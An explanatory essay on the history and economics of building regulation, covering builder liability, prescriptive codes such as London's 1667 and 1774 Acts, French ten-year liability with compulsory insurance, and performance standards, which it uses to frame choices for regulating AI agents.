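# From builder liability to prescriptive and performance-based building codes, and what the change suggests for regulating AI agents

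## Three ways to regulate the safety of a building

Building regulation sets how safe a building must be and who is responsible when it isn't. Lawmakers have done this in three ways. They can make the builder pay or go to prison after a failure, prescribe the materials and dimensions, or state a result the building must achieve, such as withstanding a fire for an hour, and let the builder decide how. Most new buildings today come under all three at once, although the usual account presents them in sequence, from ancient Babylon through the brick houses of London after the Great Fire to the codes of the 1980s and later. People who write rules for AI agents, which are AI systems that act on a user's behalf, now face much the same choice, and there is a far longer record of how each option turns out for buildings.

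### One wall, three rules

Take one brick wall of a house, with neighbours on the other side. A lawmaker who wants it to be safe could write any of these:

- If the wall falls, the builder pays for the damage.
- The wall shall be two bricks thick.
- The wall shall carry a stated load and resist fire for one hour.

Under *builder liability*, the law requires a builder to pay, make repairs or face punishment after a building fails. It applies only once a wall has collapsed or cracked badly enough for somebody to sue, although the prospect of paying should make the builder careful beforehand. The lawmaker needs to know almost nothing about walls, while the builder knows the mortar and the ground. Shavell's (1984) economic analysis, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, lists this difference in knowledge as one of four grounds for choosing between liability and regulation. No inspector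 needs to visit the site during construction, though an expert may examine the rubble afterwards to tell a court why the wall fell.

"Two bricks thick" is a *prescriptive standard*, a rule that states what to build with and how. The *Rebuilding of London Act 1666*, which Parliament actually passed in February 1667, required the lower front and rear walls of the smallest houses to be as thick as the length of two bricks. An inspector can enforce such a rule while the wall is going up, with a measuring stick and a few minutes' work. The lawmaker has the harder job, and must know, or at least believe, in advance that two bricks will be enough for every house the rule covers. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2002) reports on a workshop of American officials and academics, several of whom thought that a prescriptive rule can hide a lack of knowledge about safety.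 The rule fixes the thickness, but perhaps nobody has ever worked out how much safer that thickness makes the house.

The rule about load and fire is a *performance standard*, which states the required result and leaves the means to the regulated party. (It is also called an "outcome-based standard", though the American building-design guide WBDG reserves that term for results that officials check after people have moved in.) The builder could use brick, concrete or a material that nobody has invented yet. The "one hour" in the rule is a period of fire resistance. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry, the public inquiry into a 2017 fire in a London tower block, defines fire resistance as the time a piece of construction can withstand the heat of a standard test before it lets flame through, stops insulating the far side or, if it is loadbearing, can no longer support its test load.

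Under a performance standard, lawmakers no longer have to know how to build a wall, but they do have to know how long people need to get out of the building, what load the wall will bear in use, and whether any test can distinguish a good wall from a bad one. It also helps to consider every result that matters, which is hard to do. American regulators once required medicine containers that children could not open. Manufacturers complied, but adults also struggled with the containers, so some left their aspirin bottles open, which increased the risk of poisoning. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, describes this case in *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (The Regulatory Review, 2017).

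Like a prescriptive standard, a performance standard is meant to take effect before anything goes wrong. But an inspector can't see an hour of fire resistance by looking at a finished wall. The inspector can only check a test certificate or an engineer's calculation, and then whether the wall on the site is the same as the wall in the laboratory. Other results are easier to check. A regulator can put a meter in a factory chimney and read the emissions continuously, and participants at the workshop that Coglianese and colleagues described thought that performance standards cause less trouble in such cases. For fires and other rare disasters, somebody has to predict the performance, and the prediction can be wrong.

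### The spectrum between prescription and performance

Coglianese and colleagues place prescriptive and performance standards at the two ends of a spectrum, based on how much discretion the regulated party keeps. A rule that a wall must be "two bricks thick" leaves the builder hardly any discretion, while "the house shall be safe" leaves nearly all of it. A lawmaker can also start with a prescriptive rule and add an equivalency clause, which lets the builder either make the wall two bricks thick or show that an alternative works as well.

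A performance standard can be loose or tight. Coglianese and colleagues give the example of vegetation beside a railway line. A loose rule would require the railway to control vegetation so that it "does not become a fire hazard or obstruct visibility", while a tight rule would require that the vegetation "remains at least three feet away" from the track. Both leave the railway free to mow, spray or dig. An inspector can check three feet with a tape measure, but the railway and the inspector may disagree about whether vegetation is a "fire hazard", which depends on how dry and tall it is and what it is near. However, a railway can comply with the tight rule and still have a fire, for example if brush four feet from the track ignites in a dry summer.

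The real American rule takes the loose form. According to FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 49. Transportation § 49.213.37*, vegetation on or next to the roadbed must not become a fire hazard to structures that carry the track, obstruct the view of signs and signals, or interfere with employees' normal trackside duties.

Performance standards in building law also range from tight, such as "one hour in the standard test", to loose, such as the English requirement that external walls "adequately resist the spread of fire". A performance standard worded this generally is called a *functional requirement*. The drafters of the English requirement seem to have been unsure how loose to make it. According to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry, the 1985 regulations asked for "adequate" resistance, the 1991 regulations dropped the qualifier, and a 1999 amendment restored it. That left the person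 doing the work and the official checking it "to decide as best they could" whether a given wall was adequate.

Whether a rule is called prescriptive or performance-based is a poor guide to how much freedom it gives. A performance standard for a single pump in a factory may leave the engineer almost nothing to decide. A standard for the overall safety of a nuclear plant gives less freedom than it appears to if the regulator insists on a particular method of computer modelling and on approving the model. Where only one known method achieves the required result, a performance standard is just as restrictive as a prescriptive one, as Coglianese (2019) told American pipeline regulators in *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*.

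Most codes mix the types. According to WBDG, a typical code contains both prescriptive and performance requirements, and performance is usually judged against what following the prescriptive requirements would have achieved. In Wales, the structural requirement specifies only a result, that the building must carry its loads safely to the ground. But the Welsh Government's *Approved Document A* (2019), the official guidance on meeting that requirement, includes a table of minimum wall thicknesses. According to the Brick Development Association's *Masonry Design for Regulation A3*, builders of certain small masonry buildings of up to three storeys can either follow the guidance's simple rules or have an engineer design the building to a code of practice.

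### From Babylon to 2026

The main dates are these, with the Babylonian and American entries from WBDG and those from 1932 to 1985 from the Grenfell Tower Inquiry:

- About 1772 BCE: Hammurabi of Babylon orders the death of any builder whose house falls in and kills its owner.
- 12th century: local authorities in England begin to control building, according to Keating Chambers' *From Ronan Point to Grenfell* (2023).
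- 1667: Parliament requires Londoners to rebuild in brick or stone after a fire that, by the figures in the UK Parliament's *An Act for rebuilding the City of London*, destroyed 13,200 houses.
- Late 19th and early 20th centuries: fires in Chicago and Baltimore and an earthquake in San Francisco spur American codes, with encouragement from insurers.
- 1932: the British Standards Institution publishes BS 476, its first standard for testing how building materials and structures behave in fire.
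- 1936: Britain's Building Research Board proposes replacing local byelaws with legislation that describes the result and leaves the means open.
- Early 1950s: the government issues model byelaws on that pattern for councils outside London, with recipes that it "deemed to satisfy" the general requirements.
- 1965: new Building Regulations combine functional requirements, tighter performance standards and deemed-to-satisfy recipes.
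- 1985: their successors shrink from 306 pages to 25 and state every technical requirement as a function.
- 2017: fire engulfs Grenfell Tower, a London block of flats, and kills 72 people, 18 of them children, according to the UK Government's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 Report Government Response*.
- 2026: *The Building Regulations 2010* (2010), which kept the functional form, remain in force with amendments.

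Liability, prescription and performance did not simply replace one another in turn, because builders remained liable after codes were introduced. In 1986 H. L. Malhotra, a veteran of Britain's Fire Research Station whom the Grenfell Tower Inquiry quotes, described the shift from prescription to performance as a three-century move from strict constructional specifications towards functional requirements. That seems fair as a description of what the regulations look like, but it leaves out too much, including liability, to explain what keeps builders careful.

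Every modern system of building regulation still gives the builder some duty to pay for or repair bad work. In England, liability helped bring about the 1985 reform. By then, councils as well as builders could be held liable for defective buildings, and Michael Heseltine, the minister who began the reform, was convinced that councils' building control departments were attracting too much liability. He suggested that architects and private bodies could certify compliance instead. Malhotra also observed that flexible rules shift responsibility for a design's adequacy from the authorities to the designer or contractor. If he was right, liability matters more under performance standards.

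Theory gives a reason to expect liability and regulation to coexist. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, assumed a regulator who does not know enough about the risk and a private party who may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay in full. Under those assumptions, neither liability nor regulation alone reduces risk by the right amount, and using both is generally better. Practice in other dangerous industries fits this reasonably well. Coglianese reported on case studies of pipelines in the United States and Canada and of offshore operations in American waters and the North Sea, and regulators used every type of rule in all of them.

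Inspectors also appeared earlier than the three-stage story tends to suggest. The *Rebuilding of London Act 1666*, which prescribed the thickness of walls, also let the City appoint sworn surveyors to check that builders followed the rules. A rule about thickness does little unless somebody measures the walls. Performance standards changed the inspector's job from checking hardware against a list to judging how well a facility performs. Participants whom Coglianese and colleagues heard in 2002 reported that regulators find this change especially difficult, and several thought the whole transition might take a generation.

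Coglianese and colleagues trace the idea of setting performance goals back to Hammurabi, so the Babylonian entry belongs under performance-based regulation as well as liability.

### Rules about plans, and the question about AI agents

*Management-based regulation* requires a firm to analyse its own risks, write a plan for controlling them and follow it, without specifying either the means or the result. Coglianese and Lazer, who gave the approach its name, describe in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) how American meat and poultry processors have to identify the points in production where they can control contamination, set a limit for each point and record whether they stay within it.

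Coglianese fits this approach into one grid with the other three. The columns separate rules that name a means from rules that name an end, and the rows separate rules aimed at one contributor to the harm from rules aimed at the harm as a whole. With a house in place of his pipelines, the grid looks like this:

| | Names the means | Names the end |
|---|---|---|
| One contributor to the harm | Prescriptive standard: the wall shall be two bricks thick | Performance standard: the wall shall resist fire for one hour |
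| The harm as a whole | Management-based regulation: the builder shall study how the house could fail, write a safety plan and follow it | Liability: the builder pays if the house fails |

People often confuse management-based rules with performance-based ones. The committee whose work Coglianese was presenting found that some regulators and firms call management-based rules "performance-based", and it considered such labels misleading. The difference matters in practice because a firm can follow its plan exactly and still produce something dangerous.

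An *AI agent* is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running code, using websites or spending money, with little step-by-step human direction. A system that drafts a letter, finds the address and sends it is an agent, but one that only drafts the letter for someone to send is not.

A lawmaker could write any of the four kinds of rule for an AI agent. The law could make the developer pay for whatever the agent damages. It could prescribe a safeguard, such as a person's approval before any payment above a fixed sum. It could require the developer to write a safety plan and follow it. Or it could set a result, such as no more than one unauthorised payment in a million tasks, and leave the rest to the developer. A performance standard like this has the same attractions and difficulties for agents as for walls. Lawmakers would need to know whether anyone can check the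 figure before people start using the agent, and to decide who does the checking and who pays if the check is wrong. The questions about agents are therefore which building regime the rules of December 2026 resemble, and under what conditions an outcome-based standard would be feasible.

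## The case for holding the builder liable

A rule that makes the builder pay for a collapse doesn't need updating when builders switch from mud brick to concrete. It also compensates the victim, which neither a prescriptive nor a performance standard does on its own. But builders often can't pay for the damage they cause. The Babylonian laws, the best-known ancient version of builder liability, dealt with this problem partly through the death penalty. France has probably the most elaborate modern version, and much of it addresses the same problem.

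### Hammurabi's building laws

Laws 228 to 233 in Hammurabi's collection concern house builders. Law 228 sets the builder's fee at two shekels of silver for each sar of house, in the translation that the American trade magazine Pro Builder quotes. (A sar was about 36 square metres and a shekel about eight grams.) The other five laws deal with bad work. *Exercise Codex Hammurabi*, a university teaching text, reprints them in a scholarly translation by Martha Roth, and they amount to this:

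| Law | What goes wrong | What the builder owes |
|---|---|---|
| 229 | The house collapses and kills the householder | His own life |
| 230 | It kills the householder's son | The life of his own son |
| 231 | It kills the householder's slave | A slave of comparable value |
| 232 | It destroys property | Everything lost, plus a new house at his own expense |
| 233 | A wall buckles because the work did not "conform to specifications" | Repair of the wall, with his own silver |

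Laws 229 and 232 apply when the builder's work was unsound. A builder whose sound house fell in a flood may therefore have had a defence, though none of these laws describes one. Law 233 applies while the house is still standing and nobody has been hurt, and the word "specifications" suggests that the builder and owner agreed beforehand on what the wall should be like. All five laws protect the householder and his household, and none mentions a neighbour or a passer-by.

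Judges probably did not apply the penalties as written. The historian Amanda Podany told Kiger (2022), in *How the Code of Hammurabi Influenced Modern Legal Systems*, that most punishments in Hammurabi's time were fines. The epilogue calls the laws "just decisions", which fits a common view among Assyriologists that they were model verdicts and royal self-advertisement more than statutes. But the epilogue also invites any wronged man with a lawsuit to have the stone read aloud to him so that he can understand his case, so the king at least wanted people to think that the text mattered in court. According to the encyclopedia article *The Legal System*, Mesopotamian law also treated almost all crimes as private wrongs, so the injured party or the next of kin had to sue and argue the case in person.

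Coglianese and colleagues, among others, see Hammurabi's rule as an early performance standard. Hammurabi specified a result, a house that doesn't fall down and kill people, and left the choice of mud, brick and timber to the builder. Coglianese's grid also puts performance standards and liability in the same column.

But the laws lack any check before the collapse. They provide for no inspection and contain no test that a standing wall could fail. An inspector enforcing a rule that requires one hour of fire resistance can reject a wall before anyone moves in, whereas under law 229 people find out whether the house is sound by living in it. Law 233 comes closest to a performance standard, since a buckling wall gives some warning, but even then the builder only has to act once the fault has appeared. It seems more accurate to call these laws liability rules with an implied standard of soundness.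 The label matters because anyone who counts them as a successful performance standard might conclude that performance standards can work without inspectors.

### When liability works better than regulation

Shavell's 1984 article compares liability with safety regulation on four counts: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

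The case for liability is stronger when the builder understands the risk better than the authorities do. This is often true of an ordinary house, where the builder makes small decisions every day that no inspector will see. It is less true of fire, because a builder can put up two hundred houses in a career without seeing one burn, while a public laboratory can burn test walls every week.

Liability also tends to cost less to run than regulation. A court examines only the buildings that failed, while a regulator has to check the sound ones as well. If one house in 500 fails, 499 of every 500 inspections prevent nothing. However, each lawsuit is expensive. In a later survey, Shavell includes legal services, litigants' time and the operation of the courts among the costs, so the saving depends on failures being rare and disputes ending reasonably quickly.

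The other two factors count against liability. A builder who expects to be bankrupt, dead or untraceable by the time a wall falls has less reason to build it well. Shavell concludes that liability suits the risks behind a typical accident claim, while activities with large hazards to health or the environment need direct regulation. Buildings pose both kinds of risk, from a cracked kitchen wall, which looks like a typical claim, to a fire that destroys the whole street.

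### A builder who cannot pay

Suppose a precaution costs 60,000 and cuts the chance of a 10 million loss from 1.5% to 0.5%. The expected loss falls by 100,000, from 150,000 to 50,000. That is 40,000 more than the precaution costs, so it is worth taking.

Suppose a precaution costs 60,000 and cuts the chance of a 10 million loss from 1.5% to 0.5%. A builder who has more than 10 million in assets and is certain to be sued will take it, because it reduces the builder's expected payout by 100,000. If the builder has only 1 million, the victims bear the other 9 million of the loss. The precaution then reduces the builder's expected payout from 15,000 to 5,000, a saving of 10,000, so even an honest, well-informed builder has no financial reason to spend 60,000 on it.

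The precaution lowers the probability of the loss by one percentage point, so its 60,000 cost is worthwhile to the builder only if the builder expects to pay at least 6 million when the loss occurs. A builder with 6 million who always gets sued just reaches that figure, as does a builder with 10 million who gets sued 60% of the time. Limited assets and uncertain lawsuits compound each other, so a builder with 8 million and an even chance of being sued expects to pay only 4 million and skips the precaution.

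Hammurabi's laws avoided part of this difficulty because they could punish a builder who had no money with death. Modern states don't execute builders for negligence, and longer prison terms deter them only up to a point. This is one reason to add regulation to liability in Shavell's formal model. The same problem arises with any firm whose product can do more damage than the firm is worth, including some developers of AI agents. Insurance is another possible solution, and France has tried it on a national scale.

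### French ten-year liability

Since 1804, France's civil code has held builders liable for ten years. Criminocorpus' *Le code civil* (2023) prints the successive versions of article 1792. The original made the architect and the contractor liable if a building put up for a fixed price perished because of a construction defect, even when the fault lay in the ground. A 1967 law dropped the fixed-price condition and extended liability to everyone the owner had contracted to do the work.

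The 1978 version goes further. In French Business Law's English translation, *Article 1792 of the French Civil Code*, every builder is "liable as of right" to the owner or a later purchaser for damage that compromises the building's solidity or makes it unfit for its intended purpose. The owner doesn't have to prove that the builder was careless. The builder avoids liability only by proving that the damage had an outside cause.

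Legislators deliberately chose a broad test, "unfit for its purpose". The government's bill had covered only damage that "absolutely" prevented the use of the building. The Senate's law committee objected that nobody knew what "absolutely" would mean in law, and returned to the broader test that the courts already used. According to *The Ten-Year Rule*, by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, insurers later tried to narrow the new law's scope, and the courts responded by interpreting it broadly.

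A strict duty wasn't enough by itself. *Rapport fait au nom de la Commission des Lois constitutionnelles* (Pillet, 1977), the committee's report on the bill, described owners who had extensive rights but often no money. About 40% of contractors had no insurance, and those firms accounted for 20 to 25% of new housing. Half of the design and engineering firms and 90% of suppliers were also uninsured. Half of all claims took insurers and courts more than four and a half years to settle. The slowest quarter took more than eight and a half years, and some of those took over twenty. Meanwhile the cracks got worse, which raised the eventual repair cost.

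The precaution example helps explain why so many firms went without cover. An insurer that covered the full 10 million and charged only for expected claims would charge the careless builder 150,000. But an uninsured builder with 1 million in assets has an expected loss of only 15,000. Insurance would mostly protect other people, so voluntary insurance is least attractive to the firms whose customers need it most.

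The 1978 law made two insurance policies compulsory. Builders must insure their own ten-year liability, and whoever commissions the building must buy *building damage insurance* before work starts. Under French Business Law's *Article L242-1*, the damage insurance first pays for repairs, without any inquiry into who was responsible. The owner's insurer then tries to recover the money from the builders' insurers.

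Compulsory insurance only works if builders can get it. If an insurer turned a builder down, the bill therefore let the builder ask a central bureau to set the premium, as French drivers already could. An insurer that still refused risked losing its licence.

### What insurance does to the builder's incentives

Insurance makes sure that somebody can pay, but it can also make the builder less careful. Pillet warned that spreading the whole risk across society would lead to laxity. To prevent this, the report relied on deductibles, the part of each claim that the builder pays, and on premiums that rise after a claim. The commission that prepared the reform, under the engineer Spinetta, had suggested denying cover for a builder's gross and inexcusable fault. Pillet thought this could ruin firms to no purpose, and preferred to double or triple the deductible in such cases.

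The table applies this to the precaution that costs 60,000:

| The builder's situation | What the builder saves by taking the precaution | Worth taking for the builder? |
|---|---|---|
| Has over 10 million, no insurance, always sued | 100,000 | Yes |
| Has 1 million, no insurance, always sued | 10,000 | No |
| Fully insured, and the insurer sets the premium after checking the work | 100,000 off the premium | Yes |
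| Insured with a deductible of 100,000, and the insurer never checks | 1,000 | No |

An insured builder whom nobody checks has less reason to be careful than an uninsured one with 1 million at stake. Raising the premium after a claim doesn't help much when the loss is this rare. The deductible and the later increases would have to total 6 million, and the builder could close the firm long before paying that. Higher premiums probably work better for leaks and minor cracks, which happen often enough for a careless builder to notice the increase in next year's bill.

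So for rare and expensive failures, the insurer has to inspect the building. In the example, it is worth paying up to 40,000 for that inspection, which is the precaution's benefit minus its cost. According to Techniques de l'Ingénieur, French insurers similarly wanted to make cover for architects and contractors conditional on a technical inspection. With the inspectors' reports, they knew what they were being asked to insure and could exclude any foreseeable risk about which an inspector had expressed reservations.

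The strongest argument for liability is that it can give private companies a reason to inspect buildings before they collapse. Hammurabi's laws provided for no such check, but in France private insurers introduced one because they feared paying claims. They had money at stake in the accuracy of the inspection, which a public official usually doesn't. The drawback for owners was that an insurer might stop covering a danger once an inspector found it.

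The 1978 bill made inspectors independent of the insurers. They would work at the owner's request and carry the same presumed liability as builders. The bill barred them from building and restricted their work as designers or experts. Inspection remained optional for most buildings but became compulsory for tall ones and others with particular risks. Parliament thus supplemented the parties' incentives with regulation where a building's failure would be worst. Insurers have still kept some of their old influence. The British trade magazine Building reports that they often require the owner to appoint an inspection firm.

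Insurers also learn from failures that an individual builder may see once or never. When an owner claims on building damage insurance, the insurer sends an expert, and the Agence Qualité Construction (AQC), a body that brings the building professions together, collects the experts' reports. AQC's *Observatoire de la qualité de la construction 2021* (2021) explains that its database, Sycodés, measures how often each kind of defect occurs, and that AQC uses the results to choose subjects for prevention work. AQC's *Rapport observatoire qualité construction 2023* (2023) reports that the agency has opened the database to the public through a website. This somewhat weakens Shavell's point about knowledge, because with compulsory insurance the builder is no longer the only one who has it, and it can help other builders or the people who write codes.

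### What the French system costs

*Building* puts the compulsory insurance at about 1.5% of the cost of the works, not including the inspection firm's fee. For a house that costs €300,000 to build, the insurance would cost about €4,500.

The fullest figures come from ACPR, France's insurance supervisor. Its *Quelques statistiques concernant le marché français de l’assurance construction* (2018) reports that insurers collected an average of €2.1 billion a year in construction insurance premiums from 2011 to 2015, just over a quarter of it for building damage insurance. By 2023, premiums had passed €3 billion, more than 20% above their 2020 level, according to Statista's *Volume of construction insurance premiums in France from 2010 to 2023* (2024).

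Selling the policies took about 11% of premiums, and handling claims added 7 or 8% to what the claims cost. After selling costs, claims came to 88% of premiums on building damage policies and 130% on builders' liability policies, so insurers expected to pay out more on the liability policies than they took in. They can do this because they collect the premium when the site opens, may not pay the last claim for decades, and invest the money in the meantime. Cover for builders therefore depends on insurers' investment returns.

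The owner's insurer is supposed to recover the cost of a claim from whoever was responsible. Pillet expected it to bear the cost itself only in special cases, such as a chance event or a responsible firm that had neither insurance nor money. But according to ACPR, owners' insurers recovered, or expected to recover, about 46% of their claims costs. The rest stayed with these insurers, whose premiums owners pay. Some of that may be handling costs or damage that no builder caused, but the link between bad work and the builder's own costs still looks much weaker than the law's design suggests.

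It is harder to say whether French buildings became safer. The government predicted that within ten years claims might cost half of what they otherwise would. Pillet remarked that nothing proved this would happen. Data on premiums and claims can't settle whether the law made buildings safer, because we can't tell from them what builders would have done without it. The French system is much easier to defend as a way to get houses repaired than as a way to prevent defects.

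### Insolvency, hidden defects and fires that spread

Compulsory insurance is a good reply to the objection that builders go bankrupt, because the policy outlasts the firm. But this protection fails if the insurer goes bankrupt too. ACPR published its statistics partly because five insurers from other European countries, all active in France, had stopped business within 24 months. Four of them sold building damage cover. Insurers can easily underprice a policy that must pay out for ten years, and they may not notice the mistake until the money has gone.

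The reply also fails when owners ignore the law. A recent written question in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, cites a June 2025 report by the government's planning commission, which found that some owners still hadn't bought the insurance many years after it became compulsory. Going without it can delay repairs and leave households with more of the cost. When nobody has insured the work, owners turn to whoever still has money, as they did to local councils in New Zealand.

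Hidden defects are a harder objection. French law helps by giving owners ten years from handover to bring a claim and by presuming that the builder is responsible. A family with a cracked foundation therefore doesn't need to reconstruct what happened in the trench eight years earlier. Later purchasers get the same protection. An inspector may also catch the fault before later work covers it.

Some defects stay hidden for longer, however. A missing fire barrier inside a wall causes no cracks or leaks. If nobody opens the wall and no fire breaks out for ten years, the builder is normally safe from a claim unless the owner can prove fraud. The insurer's exposure ends at the same time, so the insurer has little reason to pay for an inspection that would prevent a loss in year fifteen. Insurance provides a company that can pay when the builder can't, but it doesn't extend the period in which either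 is liable. Lengthening that period would help, but it would make policies even harder to price and further increase the risk that an insurer fails before paying a claim.

Builder liability leaves a different gap when a fire spreads to neighbours. Article 1792 makes the builder liable to the owner and later purchasers, and the compulsory policy for housing covers the cost of repairing the building itself, according to the standard terms published by French Business Law. Neighbours have to use ordinary tort law. Pillet noted that such outsiders had more time to sue than the owner did, but after the handover they had to claim against the owner unless the builder had been at fault. Fault may be difficult to prove if the fire has destroyed the wall that was allegedly badly built.

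A legislature could close part of this gap by requiring builders to insure against harm to neighbours too. That would work for a fire that damages two or three houses, but not for one that crosses a city, because insurance depends on spreading losses among many customers who don't all suffer at once. No builder could have paid for the 13,200 houses lost in the Great Fire of London, and an insurer with most of its customers in the city would have failed too. A payment after the fire also wouldn't have given Londoners anywhere to live that winter. They needed walls that would stop the fire at the first house, and Parliament responded by specifying how to build them.

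## The case for prescribing materials and dimensions

### Why a city fire defeats liability

The Great Fire of London began in September 1666 at the premises of Thomas Farriner, a baker, who denied that he had been careless. If a court had disagreed, he could in principle have owed almost £8 million for houses and their contents, based on the figure in *London's Great Fire and its Aftermath* (Porter, 2016). By comparison, Parliament had set the government's entire revenue at £1.25 million a year. Householders had no fire insurance, and charitable collections were never enough.

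The builders of the 13,200 destroyed houses were no easier to hold responsible. Most of the houses had timber frames, so any one builder could have argued that the street would have burned anyway.

Each owner also had little reason to build a better wall. Suppose houses stand in a long row, and a fire that reaches one house has a 90% chance of spreading to the next. A fire that starts at one end will burn ten houses on average. If the owner of the second house builds a wall that cuts the chance of fire spreading from the first house to 50%, the average falls to six. The wall saves four houses on average, but the owner's own risk falls only from 90% to 50%, a saving of 0.4 of a house. The neighbours further along get the other nine-tenths of the benefit. If everybody builds such a wall, the average falls to two houses, which no owner can achieve alone.

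Disputes about liability could delay rebuilding. After a fire on London Bridge in 1633, people argued for so long over who had to rebuild that the sites were still empty in 1666. English law made tenants responsible for maintaining a house, but few would pay for a new one with only a few years left on the lease. After the Great Fire, the judges excused tenants because they weren't liable for damage by a foreign enemy, and Robert Hubert, a French watchmaker, had confessed to starting the fire. The authorities had hanged Hubert on very poor evidence, and the government continued to hold that the fire had been an accident.

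### The London Act of 1667

London had regulated building for centuries before the fire. According to *History of Building Regulations*, London's first known rules date from about 1189, and the mayor banned thatched roofs after a major fire in 1212. From 1580, successive governments told Londoners to build in brick. Timber houses still filled the City in 1666, no doubt partly because rules for new buildings leave the old ones standing.

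In *Facing up to catastrophe*, published in The Oxford Historian, the historian Ian Archer accepts that the 1667 rules had much in common with those of the early Stuart kings, but argues that the new ones had "real teeth". Under the *Rebuilding of London Act 1666*, two credible witnesses could convict a builder by swearing that a house broke the rules. The house then counted as a public nuisance, and the builder had to give a bond to demolish or correct it. A builder who refused went to gaol without bail until the work was put right, or the aldermen could have the house pulled down. Each of the City's sworn surveyors had a separate district.

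Parliament allowed "fower sortes of Buildings and noe more". Houses in by-lanes had two storeys, those on more important streets or facing the Thames had three, and those on the principal streets had four, not counting cellars and garrets. The fourth sort, mansions set back from the street, could have up to four storeys. All outside walls had to be brick or stone, except that shopkeepers could have oak in parts of the ground-floor front.

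The Act prescribed much more than wall thickness. Floor joists could span no more than ten feet and had to be no more than a foot apart. Carpenters had to keep timber at least twelve inches from the front of a fireplace's side walls. Anyone who put timber inside a chimney flue owed ten shillings, and another ten for every week it stayed there.

The Act also addressed who should pay for a wall that protects the neighbours. Whoever built first put up the *party wall*, shared by two houses, with half its thickness on each plot. The neighbour, who was one of the people the wall protected, could not build against it until he had repaid half the cost, with interest at 6%.

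A builder with a different but equally safe idea had no general way to get it approved. Thomas Morris got permission to rebuild his waterhouse beside London Bridge in timber only because Parliament exempted him by name in the Act.

### What the rules achieved

Londoners finished about 6,000 houses by the end of 1670, according to Archer, and most of the rest by 1672, according to Porter. Builders seem to have liked the standard house types and also used them in new districts outside the burnt area, where landlords began to specify which type they wanted on their land. Northampton, Southwark, Warwick and other towns obtained rebuilding Acts after their own fires.

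Enforcement didn't last as well as the house types did. Ley writes in *Building Control UK* that the City appointed three surveyors but apparently did not replace them when they died or resigned. He concludes that the Act was less successful than Parliament had intended. In the 1870s, local politicians in Sheffield deliberately prevented enforcement of the byelaws by appointing a surveyor who could neither read nor write, until organisations in the city objected.

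The effect on fires is harder to judge. Porter describes a fire in 1715 that burned as many as 100 houses and another in 1748 that burned about 90, both within the rebuilt area. The 1715 fire began with a gunpowder explosion near quays full of flammable goods, but dangerous cargo can't explain the 1748 fire, which began at a wig-maker's among coffee-houses. Garrioch (2016), in *1666 and London's Fire History*, counts fifty or more very large fires in London in the two centuries after 1666, compared with none in the four centuries before.

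That doesn't show that brick made things worse, because London was also growing quickly, and Garrioch points to shoddy building, continued use of timber and growing stores of flammable imports along the river. No later fire before the Second World War destroyed close to the 13,200 houses lost in the Great Fire, as one would expect if brick walls slowed fires without always stopping them. But the Great Fire also followed a long drought and was driven by a gale, and fire engines improved later. The walls probably helped, though nobody can say how much.

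### The 1774 Act

The 1667 Act covered only the City. Later Acts extended control to Westminster, and in 1774 Parliament passed a single set of rules for the whole built-up area. These replaced a two-year-old Act that Parliament had found "insufficient", according to vLex's text of the *Fire Prevention (Metropolis) Act 1774*. The new Act divided buildings into seven classes, or "rates". A house belonged to the first rate if it was worth more than £850 or covered more than 900 square feet of ground. Breweries, soap works, turpentine distilleries and other workshops with a high risk of fire belonged to the first rate whatever their size.

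The table compares wall thicknesses, measured in brick lengths. (One brick length was about eight and a half inches.)

| Building | Outer wall, ground storey | Outer wall, upper storeys | Party wall, ground storey | Party wall, upper storeys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1667, by-lanes | 2 | 1½ | 1½ | 1½ |
| 1667, principal streets | 2½ | 1½ | 2 | 1½ |
| 1774, first rate | 2 | 1½ | 2 | 2 |

In 1667 the thickest walls were at the front and back. By 1774 the outer walls of the largest houses had become thinner at street level, while the party walls had become thicker upstairs. The 1774 Act gives no reason for this, but thicker party walls make sense if Parliament had learned that fires mostly spread sideways from house to house.

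The 1774 Act's long title suggests that many builders had ignored the earlier rules. The Act protected builders, under certain conditions, from penalties for buildings they had already put up "contrary to law", as Courthouse Libraries BC's *Fires Prevention (Metropolis) Act, 1774* records. The new rules lasted longer than the earlier ones, and CEME's *The Rise of Public Planning* dates their first real overhaul to 1844, seventy years later. It also cites the architectural historian John Summerson's view that the Act's rates helped to standardise the houses that developers built for sale.

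### The American insurers' code

In February 1904 a fire started in the basement of the Hurst building in Baltimore. People called the building "fire-proof", but hot air rushed up its unprotected lift shaft and central staircase. The fire burned for more than 30 hours and destroyed over 1,500 buildings (Rhodes, 2015, *Conflagration in Baltimore*). The next year the National Board of Fire Underwriters, an association of insurers, published a model building code that any city could enact.

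Insurers had a financial reason to want safer cities long before they worked to prevent fires. A fire in New York in 1835 bankrupted nearly all of the city's 26 fire insurers, and many more failed after fires in Chicago and Boston in the early 1870s. But insurers responded mainly by fixing prices and building up reserves, since a company could tolerate high losses if it could raise its premiums to match. This worked well enough that only a few insurers failed after the 1904 Baltimore fire, and nearly 90% of claims were paid. Customers and state governments then fought the premium increases that followed, and insurers became much more interested in prevention. This fits the French experience only loosely, but insurers do have a reason to prevent losses when they can't simply pass the cost on.

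Insurers also knew things that a city council usually didn't. A council had its own last fire to learn from, but an insurer with customers across the country could compare the large fires that struck Jacksonville, Paterson, Baltimore and San Francisco between 1901 and 1906. Insurers pooled their loss records through regional associations, which let them work out which building features were associated with higher claims. The National Board also sent experts to inspect the districts where a large fire seemed most likely.

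Architects and engineers who examined the ruins in Baltimore found that the frames of the city's "fire-proof" buildings had survived fairly well, although the contents had burned. The historian Sara Wermiel, whom Rhodes quotes, concludes that such buildings could help stop a city fire, but not as "islands in a sea of firetraps". This may explain why insurers wanted a law instead of relying on strict policy conditions. An insurer can refuse to cover a firetrap, but fire can still spread from it to an insured building next door.

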